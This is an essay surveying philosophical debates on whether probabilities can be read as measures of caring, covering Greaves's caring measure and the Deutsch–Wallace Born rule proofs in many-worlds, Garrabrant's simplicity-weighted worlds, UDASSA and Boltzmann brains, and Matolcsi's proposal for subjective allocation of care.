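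In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), Dai asked why people divide their preferences into beliefs and values. A commenter offered two tentative reasons. An agent with a probability and a utility function has to update only the probability, whereas an agent with two measures like Nesov's has to update both. And people who share a prior can tell each other their conclusions without passing on all their evidence. These are good reasons to separate beliefs from values, but the separation can be useful even if no fact about the agent determines how to make it.

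### Belief as more than a pattern of choice

We could tell Anna from Ben by asking them what they think, but economists have often wanted firmer evidence. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983) supplement a person's actual preferences with those the person would have if the states had stipulated probabilities. If both imagine that the coin is fair, Anna no longer minds whether she wins a dollar on heads or on tails, while Ben still values the dollar nine times as much on heads. These hypothetical preferences reveal their utilities, which we can then use to infer their beliefs from their actual bets.

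This works, but only by relying on more than people's choices, which *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) argues any complete solution must do. It is also hard to apply to Clara. She can imagine that only one of the two worlds exists and that each is equally likely to be real, but her answer would be about a situation quite unlike the one she thinks she is in. Garrabrant expected his own choices to change somewhat in such a case.

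Actual choices can reveal more about people's beliefs if people can influence which state occurs. Suppose that Anna and Ben each hold a ticket that pays ten dollars on heads, and that neither cares how the coin lands apart from the money. They can swap the coin for one that almost always lands heads, in return for a smaller payout. Anna will give up at most a dollar, because she already thought heads 90 per cent likely. Ben, who thought heads less likely, will give up almost five. Baccelli shows that such influence can identify a person's beliefs if it is varied enough and if how much the person cares about each state does not depend on what they do. He also shows that choices can sometimes identify the beliefs of people who do not maximise expected utility. Neither result helps here, because an updateless agent does maximise expected utility, and its policy changes what happens in a world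 without changing the world's weight.

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to define belief in terms of choices. In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. He is confident that the mountain he sees is Everest and not K2, but he will not bet on it because he is indifferent among all things. They argue that if such a monk is conceivable, no account that defines degrees of belief in terms of preferences can be right. The example seems even more damaging to the claim that probability can only be a measure of caring, since the monk has credences but cares about nothing.

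Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, thinks the problem would remain even if nobody could be as indifferent as the monk, because many agents who do have preferences could hold any of several different sets of beliefs that fit them. On this view, it misses the point to reply that even the monk would surely prefer an end to suffering to a kick in the shins.

Elliott answers by asking what the monk would prefer if he kept his beliefs and acquired some desires. For example, he might want a prize and have to choose between a bet that pays the prize if the mountain is Everest and a sure thing worth 90 per cent as much. He would be indifferent if his credence that the mountain is Everest were 0.9, but would take the sure thing if it were 0.5. Two monks with no desires can therefore differ in what they would choose if they had some.

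A defender of the caring reading can borrow this answer and say that the monk's caring measure is how he would divide his concern between worlds if he had any, much as someone with no money can have a will that splits the estate 70 to 30. But Elliott's test assumes that the new desires are equally strong whether or not the mountain is Everest. If they were nine times as strong if it is Everest, a monk with a credence of 0.5 would be indifferent too. Elliott could rule this out with David Lewis's principle that we should attribute to people the beliefs and desires that make sense given their evidence and the lives they have led. Credence would then have a role independent of choice, which is what Eriksson and Hájek wanted.

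The defender would do better to claim only that an updateless agent's prior measures caring, not that all probability does. The monk is confident about Everest because he is looking at it, whereas an updateless agent has its prior before it observes anything and uses it to rank policies, which the monk has no need to do. His example counts against the broader claim, but the narrower one could still be true even if his credence does not measure caring. However, on the usual Bayesian account, the monk arrived at his credence by conditioning a prior. If that prior measured caring, the defender has to explain how looking at a mountain turned a measure of caring into a belief.

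## Caring about the branches of a quantum world

Suppose Dora is about to measure an electron's spin, and the result "up" has a Born weight of 1/3 and "down" a weight of 2/3. If she accepts the many-worlds interpretation, she is certain that both results will occur, each seen by a different successor of hers, so it is hard to see what could have a probability of 1/3.

Being positive and summing to 1 does not make the Born weights probabilities. Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, compare them to the fraction of red marbles in a jar. If 43 of 100 marbles are red, that fraction is not the probability of anything until somebody picks a marble, and in the many-worlds reading nobody picks a branch. Wallace (2002), in *Everettian Rationality*, divides the difficulty into two problems. The incoherence problem is how Dora can treat the result as uncertain when every result occurs.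 The quantitative problem is why, if she can, she should use the Born weights and not some other numbers.

### Care in place of uncertainty

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, replied that someone in Dora's position has nothing to be uncertain about, and does not need to be uncertain. After the measurement there will be two people, each connected to Dora by memory and causation as anyone is connected to their earlier self. Greaves assumes that this connection is enough to make each of them Dora's future self. Dora should therefore fully expect to see up and fully expect to see down, though neither person will see both.

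Dora still has decisions to make. In Greaves's example, she can sign a form before the measurement. If she signs, her up successor has to eat olives, which she hates, and her down successor gets chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. If chocolate is worth 1, olives −1 and nothing 0, Dora should sign when she cares more about her down successor than about her up successor.

Greaves draws here on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that caring about one's future just means caring about whoever is connected to one's present self in the right way. On this view, Dora has the same reason to care about each of her two successors as anyone else has to care about their only one. This does not tell her how to divide her care between them, so Greaves uses Savage's theorem, replacing his possible states with actual branches, and calls the resulting numbers a caring measure. If Dora's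 caring measure for the down branch is 2/3, she will pay up to two thirds of a dollar for a ticket that pays her down successor a dollar. As in Savage's theory, this assumes that a dollar is worth the same in both branches.

In 2002 Wallace took the opposite view, which he called subjective uncertainty and credited to the philosopher Simon Saunders. On this view, Dora should feel unsure which successor she will become even though she knows all the objective facts. Saunders argued by elimination. Dora should not expect oblivion, because having two successors is nothing like dying. Nor should she expect to be both of them at once, because they see different things and do not share a mind. So she should expect to be one or the other, without knowing which. Greaves answered that Dora should expect to become each of them, because uncertainty is ignorance of some fact and there is no fact about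 which successor is the real Dora. Greaves compares the question to asking exactly where an electron is when its quantum state gives it no exact position.

Dora could be uncertain later if she sleeps through the measurement, because each successor will then wake up not knowing which branch she is in. Greaves accepts this and agrees that Dora could plan today for the bets those successors would want. But Greaves thinks this hides the real reason for the plan, which is that Dora cares more about one successor than the other. Tappenden, in *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019), reverses the order of explanation. In his version, Dora has to care about which bets she would regret not having made once she was in that state of ignorance. Huw Price, in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), found Greaves's case against subjective uncertainty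 fairly persuasive and thought her approach the right one "if anything is".

### Deriving the Born weights

The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that rationality alone obliges Dora to use the Born weights. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, turned the argument into a rigorous proof. By then he justified Dora's interest in the bets by her concern for her future selves, so the proof is open to Greaves as well. Its main premises about rational preference are these:

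- The agent can rank the available acts, and the ranking is transitive.
- If all her future selves would prefer one follow-up to another, she prefers it now. Wallace calls this diachronic consistency.
- She does not mind extra branching that leaves all her successors with the same rewards.
- She cares only about the physical state in which an act leaves her branch, and not about how the act produced it.
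- A small enough change to two acts never reverses her preference between them.

Wallace also assumes that the agent can divide a branch in any proportions and can erase the record of a result while keeping the reward.

The first step concerns two results, up and down, each with a weight of 1/2. Bet A pays a prize on up, and bet B pays the same prize on down. Suppose that after the payment Dora's successors erase every trace of the spin. Either bet then leaves one branch of weight 1/2 with a prize and one of weight 1/2 without. The final states are the same, so she is indifferent between the two bets with erasure. Her successors do not mind the erasure, so by diachronic consistency she does not mind it either, and she must also be indifferent between A and B without erasure. She therefore cares equally about the two branches. If the weights were 2/3 and 1/3, the final states would differ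 and the argument would fail.

Deutsch reached the same result with an algebraic argument, which Wallace reconstructed in 2002. Let V be the value of a bet that pays 10 dollars on up and 4 on down. Replacing each payment x with 14 − x swaps the two payments. Deutsch assumes that negating every payment negates the bet's value, and that adding 14 dollars to every payment adds 14 dollars to its value, so the new bet is worth 14 − V. But swapping the payments does not change the bet's value when the amplitudes are equal, so V = 14 − V, and V is 7, the average of the two payments.

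The second step extends this to unequal weights. Bet C pays a prize on down, which has weight 2/3. Bet D uses a different measurement, with three results of weight 1/3 each, and pays the prize on two of them. After winning bet C, Dora's successor can make another measurement with two equally weighted results, which divides her branch into two branches of weight 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3 each.

| Bet | Branches with the prize | Branches without it |
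|---|---|---|
| C | One of weight 2/3 | One of weight 1/3 |
| C with a further split | Two of weight 1/3 | One of weight 1/3 |
| D | Two of weight 1/3 | One of weight 1/3 |

The last two rows match, so the final states are the same once the records are gone. Dora does not mind the extra split, so she must be indifferent between C and D. The argument from the first step applies to any two of D's three branches, so she gives a third of her care to each, and two thirds in total to the two with the prize. She must therefore give two thirds of her care to the single prize branch of bet C, which equals that branch's Born weight.

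The same method works for any fraction. If the weights are m/n and (n − m)/n, she can divide the first branch into m parts and the second into n − m, all of equal weight. An irrational weight lies between fractions as close to it as one likes, which leaves only one possible value for it.

Wallace's result is much stronger than Savage's theorem, which allows two rational people with the same evidence to disagree about the chance of rain. If Wallace's premises are correct, Dora can like or dislike anything, but she cannot choose how much weight to give each branch.

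### Measurement neutrality

Deutsch's proof relied on an unstated premise, which Wallace identified and named measurement neutrality. It requires a rational agent to be indifferent between two bets on the same measurement of the same state, with the same payments, even if the measuring devices work differently.

The second step relies on the premise of measurement neutrality. One device might measure Dora's electron directly and produce two branches. Another might first couple the electron to a second system and produce three, two of which count as "down". Both devices measure the same spin, so measurement neutrality requires her to value bets on them equally. The 2009 proof has no premise by that name, but indifference to extra branching plays the same role in it.

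This seems harmless if Dora is uncertain which successor she will become. She will either win the prize or not, and the machine's inner workings don't matter. In *Three kinds of branching universe*, Wallace (2005) says that indifference to extra branching is "compulsory" on this view, because an act that gives every successor the same reward is certain to give her that reward. The paper is unpublished, and Wallace keeps it online with a warning that he may no longer endorse it.

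On Greaves's reading, the two devices produce different sets of people whom Dora cares about. One device produces a winner and a loser, while the other produces two winners and a loser. Someone who cares about all her successors might well care how many of them win. Greaves therefore concedes that measurement neutrality is less intuitive on her reading, and calls it the weak point of the proof. She still thinks it is true, but only because it follows from the Born rule, which she accepts for other reasons.

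### Counting branches instead

The obvious alternative is to care equally about every branch, since every successor is equally real. Dora would then care as much about the up branch as the down branch, whatever their weights.

Wallace's 2005 paper gives an example in which counting branches leads to a contradiction. A quantum coin lands heads in one branch and tails in another, and only the heads successor tosses a second coin. If Dora counts branches after the first toss, she gives heads half of her care. A different device could produce the same three final branches in one step, and she would then give heads two thirds, because two of the three have heads. But once no record remains of which process took place, the final states are identical, so she should value a bet on heads equally in both cases. Born weights avoid the conflict because two tosses of a fair coin give branches of weight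 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, while an even three-way split gives 1/3 each, and these are different states.

Someone who counts branches could reply that only the final branches matter, and give heads two thirds in both cases. She would then have to care about later branching, which Wallace's premises forbid. He admits this gap and leaves it to the reader to close. Her main problem is that branching never stops, so she has no final set of branches to count.

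Greaves and Wallace also make a more basic objection: there is no definite number of branches. Branches form through decoherence, a process without sharp boundaries that makes interference between parts of the quantum state negligible. A physicist who described the dial on Dora's device to the nearest micrometre would find far more branches than one who described it to the nearest millimetre, but the total weight of the "up" branches would be almost the same. Greaves concludes that equal care for every branch is incoherent.

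This defeats branch counting as a general rule, but not every version of it. Dora could stipulate how finely to divide the branches, for instance by counting one for each distinguishable experience. Her choice would be arbitrary, and Wallace argues that nobody can really care about an artefact of a description. He compares it to wanting to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body, a wish that could never guide anyone's behaviour. But a stipulated count could guide behaviour in simple cases, and Dai allows people some arbitrariness in their values. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (Baxter 2026) mentions a new proposal by Khawaja that ties the count to observations.

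Another kind of counting is compatible with the Born weights. According to *Local theories with parallel realities and the epistemic view* (2025), Saunders has proposed that there are a great many branches, and that the numbers of branches with each result are in nearly the same ratio as the Born weights. The match becomes exact as the number of branches goes to infinity. Someone who cared equally about all of these branches would make the choices Greaves recommends.

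### Required care and free care

Greaves does not think the proof would persuade anyone who doubted its conclusion. She still holds that a rational person cares about her successors in proportion to their Born weights, and accepts this as "something of a primitive". She argues in part that the alternatives fail. Suppose Dora instead sets her care by squaring the Born weights and rescaling them to sum to 1. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 become 4/9 and 1/9, which rescale to 4/5 and 1/5. But if someone describes the first branch as two branches of weight 1/3 each, all three squares are equal, so the pair gets 2/3 of her care instead of 4/5. How much she cares about the same people would then depend on how finely someone described the branches.

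Greaves also compares the rule to self-interest. A person can consistently refuse to care about her own future, but this does not show that prudence is optional. In the same way, Greaves says, someone can consistently ignore the weights. Such people will tend to die out in high-weight branches, and although they won't mind this, they are still irrational.

Dai and Garrabrant use the same phrase, but they treat the caring measure as a free choice of values, whereas Greaves holds that rationality fixes it at the Born weights. Dora divides her care among her own successors, while Dai's agent divides it among whole worlds, including many where it has no successor. Greaves also keeps ordinary credences for other questions, such as whether the many-worlds reading is true.

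The quantum state assigns a number to each branch, so Greaves needs only to argue that Dora should care about each branch in proportion to that number. Dai and Garrabrant have no agreed measure of this kind for the worlds of Tegmark's multiverse. Garrabrant was willing to defer to an objective measure if there was one, so he might well accept the Born weights for branches and still choose freely how much to care about different mathematical structures.

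But the fact that a quantity is physical does not give anyone a reason to care about it. In *Probability in the Everett World*, Price asks what in the many-worlds picture makes one caring measure better than another. He imagines a Heretic who derives a different quantum state from the correct one by a fixed procedure, then applies the Born rule to it. Her rule is more complicated than Greaves's, but complexity is a weak reason to call someone's concerns irrational.

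### Irrational or merely different

Anyone whose preferences do not fit the Born rule must violate one of Wallace's premises, but it is less clear whose preferences fail to fit it. Ben, who cared nine times as much about what happened if a coin landed heads, might care about up branches in the same way. He would then prefer bet A to bet B even when both results have a weight of 1/2. This seems to violate the first step of the proof, which requires him to be indifferent between the bets once his successors have erased the result.

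Ben can answer that a prize won on up is a better prize, and that erasing the result destroys something he values. Wallace allows answers of this kind. He describes wanting to toss a coin to decide which of two friends gets his last square of chocolate, although he slightly favours one of them. He explains that getting the chocolate by a fair process is a different outcome from getting it as the favourite. If Ben may describe his prizes in the same way, he satisfies all the premises, and the theorem represents his choices, which have not changed, with equal weights and with utilities nine times as large on up. Caring in this way is therefore merely different, and the theorem determines only which part of it is called the weight.

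Preferences that depend on the number of branches, or on a nonlinear function of their weights, are harder to defend. In *Has the Born rule been proven?*, Finkelstein (2009) defends several people with unusual preferences. His Egalitarian wants his descendants in different branches to do about equally well. When the branches have equal weights, he prefers a bet that pays $2 or $3 to one that pays $1 or $4, though both have an expected value of $2.50. Price has also objected that a rational agent may care about how goods are distributed between branches.

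Wallace would call the Egalitarian irrational because the Egalitarian's descendants do not share his aim. Each of them cares about equality among their own descendants and not about people in the other branch, so they may undo his plans. Wallace allows isolated conflicts of this kind, but argues that because people branch constantly, widespread conflicts would make agency impossible. Finkelstein replies that nobody makes decisions that often. He adds that someone who follows the Born rule also has a concern that her descendants lack, because they take no interest in the weight of the branch they are in. Wallace's answer to this, from 2005, is that if there is no finest division into branches, no descendant has a branch with its own weight to ignore.

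An updateless Egalitarian would avoid the conflict. His descendants would keep his original preferences and still care about people in the other branch, so they would have no reason to undo his plans. They would instead reject the premise that only the state of one's own branch matters. An updateless agent also rejects this premise when it pays Omega for the sake of a world where the coin fell the other way, though an ordinary agent may find the premise obvious.

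Finkelstein's Stoic satisfies every premise but ignores the weights. He believes that after any bet there will be some branch, however small its weight, in which all the money in the universe has quantum tunnelled into his pocket. He expects to find himself in that branch, so he is indifferent between all bets. The theorem represents him as valuing every reward equally, although he would rather have a dollar than nothing. Finkelstein concludes that excluding him would require another premise, which people would adopt only to save the Born rule. But the Stoic's reasoning depends on his expecting to become one particular successor. On Greaves's account, he has no excuse for neglecting the other successors, because he will become all of them.

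### The derivation in 2026

The proof's logic has held up better than its premises. In *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Mandolesi (2018) followed up a check of the formal argument with a study of its concepts and axioms, and denied that the proof shows the Born rule to be the rational way to decide. He also repeated an older worry about circularity. Wallace defines the branches using decoherence, which only makes the interference between them small in amplitude. Ignoring that interference seems to require a reason to think that small amplitudes matter little, which is close to what Wallace is trying to prove.

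*Unified Quantum Dynamics* (2025) reports that there is still no generally accepted derivation of the Born rule. Adlam and Barandes argue that there cannot be one in the many-worlds reading. The natural reason for Dora to be rational in Wallace's sense is that it makes success more likely, but nobody can give that reason before deriving a notion of likelihood. Some of her successors will break all his rules and prosper. Adlam and Barandes call them "Costanza agents", after a character in the sitcom *Seinfeld* who succeeds by doing the opposite of what seems sensible. Calling these successors improbable would assume what Wallace set out to prove.

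They also reject the fallback of stipulating that credences should match the Born weights. Such a rule would mean nothing in most possible worlds, which have no quantum amplitudes, and its defenders would have no answer to someone who declined to follow it. Greaves's primitive rule about caring is open to the same complaint. If no rule constrains how much people care about each branch, the complaint no longer applies, since nobody claims that the person who declines is making a mistake. But then the Born weights have no special authority either, and it is harder to explain why quantum experiments should count as evidence for them.

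Baxter responded to Adlam and Barandes later in 2026 by adding the Born rule to the theory as a postulate. On his account, the probabilities concern which result a future successor will have on record, not which results exist. He compares this to dealing four aces to four players. Someone will certainly get the ace of spades, but each player has a 1/4 probability of getting it. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the players are already separate people before the deal and Dora's successors are not. He also argues that theories in which only one result occurs have to postulate the Born rule too. If he is right, Dora has objective probabilities and does not need a caring measure in their place.

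*The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) derives the Born weights without appealing to rational choice, utility or betting. It requires a record's weight to stay stable when the record is divided more finely, much as Greaves did when she rejected squared weights. The proof shows which weights the structure of the theory permits, so it does not establish how much Dora should care about each of her successors.

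## Weighting worlds when every mathematical structure exists

There are no Born weights for dividing care among all the structures in Tegmark's multiverse. In 2014 Garrabrant proposed caring more about worlds with simple laws.

### A dialogue about worlds nobody runs

Garrabrant presented the idea in *Preferences without Existence*, a dialogue between A and B. A describes creatures that have evolved in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple fixed rule. One of them has invented a machine that would destroy their world, and others are trying to stop him. B hopes they succeed. A then says that nobody will ever learn how the simulation ends, and later that the project has been cancelled and nobody will run the simulation. B still hopes they succeed, because B cares about what follows from the rule, and that doesn't depend on anyone running the simulation.

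B cares less only when A admits that the actual rule takes millions of bits to describe and was not the Game of Life after all. B still wants the creatures to survive, but much less strongly, because B finds a rich world that grows from simple beginnings more beautiful and more important than one that needs complicated rules. B calls this a personal preference.

A objects that someone who rejects existence has no way to say how likely different worlds are. B replies that this makes no difference to decisions because, as with the umbrella, the arithmetic is the same whether the weights stand for how likely simple worlds are or how much they matter. A also asks why we find ourselves in a simple world, but B thinks the question assumes the measure of existence that B rejects.

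An agent using these weights may have to make surprising sacrifices. One commenter imagined three simulations of the same person, at the level of neurons, molecules and quantum states. All three usually make the same choices, but the neuron version needs a much shorter program. If the person in the quantum version shares B's preferences, she should do what is best for the neuron version, even if that makes her own world worse. An updateless agent that interpreted the same weights as beliefs would make the same sacrifice. Garrabrant found this plausible, but thought we understand far too little to act on it.

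### What a bit is worth

Simplicity weighting makes B's preference precise by giving an n-bit world a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Dai used this rule as his example of a neutral-looking prior. A 20-bit world gets 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of a 25-bit world, so B would give up one unit of utility in the first only to gain more than 32 units in the second.

The weights must have a finite sum, which requires a restriction on what counts as a program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, each with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so if every string counted, the programs of each length would have a total weight of 1 and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. The usual solution is to require every program to mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of a longer one. If a fair coin is tossed forever to produce an endless sequence of bits, the chance that the sequence begins with a given n-bit program is 2⁻ⁿ, which equals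 the program's weight. The sequence cannot begin with two different programs, so the weights add up to at most 1.

The choice of machine can even reverse such a preference. Suppose two universal machines can each imitate the other using a 10-bit program. Changing machines alters the length of any world's shortest program by at most 10 bits. The 20-bit world might need 30 bits on the second machine, and the 25-bit world only 15. A ratio of 32 to 1 in favour of the first world would become 32,768 to 1 in favour of the second world. For any pair of worlds, changing machines can shift the ratio by a factor of at most 2²⁰, about a million, in either direction.

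One reader complained in the comments on Paul Christiano's post *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* that this constant factor leaves enough freedom to fit almost any laws of physics. Dai asked which machine to use, and Christiano replied that he had no idea how to choose.

### "Physics racism"

Several readers of Garrabrant's dialogue asked why people should matter less because they live under complicated laws. One argued that we care about people, not the physics underneath them, so ugly physics is no reason to care less. Kokotajlod could see that complicated worlds might be less beautiful in some abstract way, but he still felt that he ought to help the people in them if he could. In the comments on Benya's reply to the dialogue, he told Garrabrant that he would once have condemned caring less about people in complicated worlds as "physics racism".

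Dai had already suggested how someone might avoid this charge. They could treat every infinite tape of bits as an input to a universal machine and care about all the tapes equally. Half of their care would go to tapes that begin with 0 and half to tapes that begin with 1, each half would be split equally by the second bit, and so on. But a simple world requires only a few particular bits at the start of the tape, and the machine never reads the rest. One tape in 2²⁰ produces the 20-bit world and one in 2²⁵ produces the 25-bit world, so equal care for all tapes again favours the first by 32 to 1. Dai suggested that one could describe this as more copies of the simple world, which some people might find easier to accept than caring less about anyone.

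Garrabrant justified his own weights similarly, but he wouldn't speak of "more copies", because he recognised no way of counting them except the one he had chosen. He also denied that his weights were unfair. If one group of worlds needs 20 fewer bits than another, he treats it as about a million times as important. This need not mean that one person in the first group counts for as much as a million in the second, because both groups are infinite and one can match each member of either group with a million members of the other. Neither group is objectively larger, so a critic has to choose some other measure before calling his unfair. Kokotajlod distrusted this appeal to infinity and compared it to the reasoning of someone who expects to win the lottery because a large enough universe contains infinitely many futures in which they win.

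Dai's proposal treats tapes equally, but his critics were asking whether people are treated equally. If the tapes that produce a simple world are separate copies of it, more people live in simple worlds, and giving those worlds more weight is not prejudice. If the tapes are only different descriptions of one world, its inhabitants get more care because their world has more descriptions. Garrabrant considered a related worry under Benya's post. He felt that a million repetitions of one good thing were worth less than a million different good things, but suspected that this intuition applies only within a single world. Even if he was right, the machine determines which tapes produce which worlds, so care that is equal on one machine can be unequal on another.

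Benya shared most of Garrabrant's picture but thought Garrabrant's weights fell too steeply. Benya considered a plan to behave as if some worlds might be more real than others, and to act on Garrabrant's view only after a very disorderly event. In one such event, a bell rings and a voice tells everyone on Earth that they live in Tegmark's multiverse and that it has no objective measure. If the announcement takes a thousand extra bits to specify, simplicity weighting divides the importance of the worlds where it occurs by about 10³⁰¹. Under that weighting, it would be foolish to give up anything in orderly worlds to do well in those. But the plan seemed sensible to Benya, who concluded that one strange event reduces a world's importance by far less than that.

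The plan also guards against error, since Benya thought Garrabrant was probably right about existence but was not certain. If existence does mean something, it matters a great deal whether you really get hit by a car today, and much less whether a world contains one odd announcement. Garrabrant replied with the argument about tapes, which Benya thought missed the point. A person can pick out "the usual world with one disorderly event" in a few words, even though no short program can, and how much Benya cared about a world seemed to depend on how simply it could be described in words, not on the length of the program.

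### Weighting moments as well as worlds

Even if a world's weight falls steeply with the length of its program, the weighted number of inhabited planets can be infinite, because a short program can produce a very large world. Suppose that for every n, some n-bit program produces a world with 2ⁿ inhabited planets. If each of these worlds has weight 2⁻ⁿ, it adds 2⁻ⁿ · 2ⁿ = 1 to the total, and there are infinitely many of them.

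UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", deals with this by weighting moments of experience as well as worlds. Dai devised it before updateless decision theory, which he came to prefer, and Christiano's post sets out the same idea. A moment's description consists of a program for the world and a second program that finds the moment within it. If these are n and k bits long, the moment's weight is 2⁻ⁿ · 2⁻ᵏ. The 2⁻ᵏ factors for a world's moments also sum to at most 1, so the moments together never weigh more than the world itself, however many people live there.

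Christiano applied this to a simulated person running on a computer two atoms thick. Suppose the computer splits into two computers, each an atom thick. There are now two copies of the person, but each takes one more bit to locate and so gets half the original weight, which leaves the total weight unchanged.

Some people take these weights to be amounts of reality fluid. On the caring reading, they measure how much an agent cares about what happens at each moment. On both readings, the complaint about fairness now arises within a single world. A commenter under *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* asked whether a person named Jones could be described more briefly as the person nearest to a landmark, such as a giant black hole. If so, Jones counts for more than an equally happy person farther from the black hole, though both live under the same laws.

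### Boltzmann brains

This is odd, but UDASSA also offers an answer to a problem in cosmology. Many physicists expect the universe to end in a state where particles drift at random. Very occasionally, some of these particles will form a working brain with false memories, known as a Boltzmann brain. If this state lasts forever, infinitely many Boltzmann brains will have exactly your memories, but perhaps only finitely many brains with those memories will have an ordinary history.

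This is awkward for anyone who thinks they are equally likely to be any of the observers who share their evidence. *Indifference and Bias in Self Locating Probability* (2026) repeats Elga's 2025 point that such a person has only two options, both sceptical. They can deny that the duplicates exist, contrary to science, or conclude that they are probably hallucinating. But if they are hallucinating, they have little reason to trust the physics that predicted the duplicates.

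UDASSA does not give these observers equal weight. The number of random arrangements that occur before a particular brain appears grows exponentially with the number of atoms in the brain, so specifying when it appears takes a number of bits roughly proportional to the number of atoms. A commenter under Christiano's post compared this to a library that contains every possible book, where specifying a book's location takes as much information as its text. An ordinary brain should get far more weight because it has a shorter description, which starts from the laws of physics and then picks out a planet and a time.

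When Matolcsi made this argument in 2026, a reader found a flaw. One can describe the ordinary brain first and then add an instruction to find its first exact copy in the final chaos. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the copy has about a millionth of the ordinary brain's weight, much more than the argument implied. The reader added that some machines might carry out this search by default, so avoiding the copy would take extra bits, and further evidence would never correct the difference. Matolcsi accepted the main point but thought Boltzmann brains still shouldn't affect decisions much, because their weight is probably small and nobody can do much to help them.

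He also found a version of UDASSA that he liked better, which gives weight to simple probability distributions over moments rather than to single moments. The original version has trouble with randomness. It implies that the results of a long series of quantum measurements probably come from some simple hidden formula, because random results take a great many bits to write out. The new version needs only a short description of the distribution the results come from.

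In this version, some broad distributions consist mostly of Boltzmann brains and still have substantial weight. But *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, the last post in Matolcsi's series, observes that almost all of these brains experience chaos, so an agent's choice of what to do when it sees an orderly world affects hardly any of them. The agent can therefore plan for the ordinary brains without first deciding whether it is a Boltzmann brain.

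### Monuments and printed programs

If living near a landmark increases people's weight, they have a reason to build one. Matolcsi imagines a universe with many civilisations, one of which builds a golden obelisk larger than any other. "The civilisation with the largest obelisk" is a short description, so everything that happens there gains weight. If it used to take 60 bits to pick out this civilisation and now takes 30, a party around the obelisk counts for 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as much as before.

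The other civilisations can do the same calculation, so each has a reason to build a bigger obelisk. This race might do some good at first by moving weight from lifeless rock to inhabited planets. After that, any weight one civilisation gains comes from the others. They could agree to stop, but Matolcsi expects some to keep building and the race to consume a large share of everyone's resources.

His second case concerns people whose universe will eventually run out of usable energy. They write a program for a better world, with unlimited time and resources, and include complete copies of their brains. The program is so long that the better world has almost no weight, and they can't run it because it would need infinite time. So they print the program and cover the galaxies with copies. A short program can now produce the better world by running this universe, finding the most common text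 in it and running that text as a program. The printing has therefore given the better world far more weight, although nobody has run it.

The rules for assigning weights don't change in either case. "Find the most common text in this universe and run it" was always a short program, and the printers only determine which world it produces. An updateless agent that cared about worlds in proportion to their simplicity would have a good reason to print. The obelisks affect only someone who also weights moments within a world, but the printed program affects B as well.

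Matolcsi considers both results silly. They are a serious problem for anyone who believes in reality fluid, because it is hard to believe that a monument could make its builders more real. If the weights instead measure how much he cares about each world, he can refuse to care more about a world just because somebody has printed its program. This is reasonable, but anyone who does it no longer cares about worlds strictly in proportion to their simplicity.

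### Care spread over many distributions

Matolcsi's own proposal is Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care. An agent uses moral judgement to choose a collection of distributions over worlds and moments, and gives each a share of its care. Each distribution can contribute at most its share to the agent's total value. One distribution might cover all of space and time, with weights that fall by 1 per cent for every billion years after the Big Bang. If it has a 2 per cent share, filling the universe with joy contributes the full 2 per cent. The share stays at 2 per cent even if astronomers find a hundred times as many stars as they expected. Raising the joyful fraction of the distribution from 0.002 to 0.003 adds 0.02 · 0.001, or 0.00002, to the agent's total.

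This lets Matolcsi exclude obelisks and printed programs with what he calls a "no shenanigans" clause. He does not define the clause precisely. He says that he is still working out his values and has no duty to make them mathematically elegant.

He gives only about 0.1 per cent of his care to distributions based on mathematical simplicity. As a mathematician, he finds simplicity attractive, but he doesn't see why it should matter more than drama. One could rank all worlds by drama and give half the weight to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on. Other distributions might favour beautiful worlds, or good ones, or terrible ones in need of improvement. He considers it cheating to care only about simple worlds from the start, because simplicity became so appealing only after people saw simple physical laws succeed.

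These preferences lead to fairly ordinary behaviour. A person who cares about dramatic worlds should get a sword if there are dragons nearby, but Matolcsi has seen none. His actions could still affect the most dramatic world indirectly, for instance if a god there had created our orderly world as a place to raise heirs. He sees no reason why such a god should prefer simple physics, so he gives the idea the same 0.1 per cent he gives simplicity, then divides it by four because the story is contrived. His influence on all the unusual distributions together is then about 0.025 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent on the simple ones, so the unusual ones account for a fifth of the total. He then lowers that share to about 1 per cent, mostly because he has no idea what such a god would want.

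Matolcsi admits that the numbers are made up. The argument also depends on his low estimate of how often the rulers of other worlds would care about simple worlds, and that estimate looks much like a belief. More generally, he worries that he could adjust his weights for each new puzzle until he got the answer he wanted.

### Limits on the weights

If the weights sum to 1, at most a hundred worlds can have a weight of 1 per cent or more, and at most a million can have one millionth or more. There is no limit to how complicated a world can be, so nearly all complicated worlds must get very little weight. The forum discussion *Is simplicity truth indicative* includes a similar argument about hypotheses. In any list of infinitely many hypotheses, each simple one has a finite position, and the more complicated ones come later on average.

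This requirement restricts only the far end of the list. Someone could give half of their care to one very complicated world full of dragons and still satisfy it, and so could someone who ranked worlds by how dramatic they are. Garrabrant did not want even this requirement to limit the multiverse itself. When a commenter told him that his weights should have a finite sum, he called it a great point, but attributed the limit to his own finite mind, which can only consider a finite part of what there is.

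Dai suggested another constraint in the comments on Benya's post. A brain holds a finite amount of information, so its way of dividing care must have a finite description. One can construct a universal weighting by mixing all the weightings that a program can compute, halving each one's share for every bit of its description. If k bits are enough to describe a person's weights, the mixture gives every world at least 2⁻ᵏ times the weight that person does. In this sense, nobody's care can differ too much from a universal weighting. Dai thought this might explain why such a weighting looks fairly reasonable to us even if it does not match our values.

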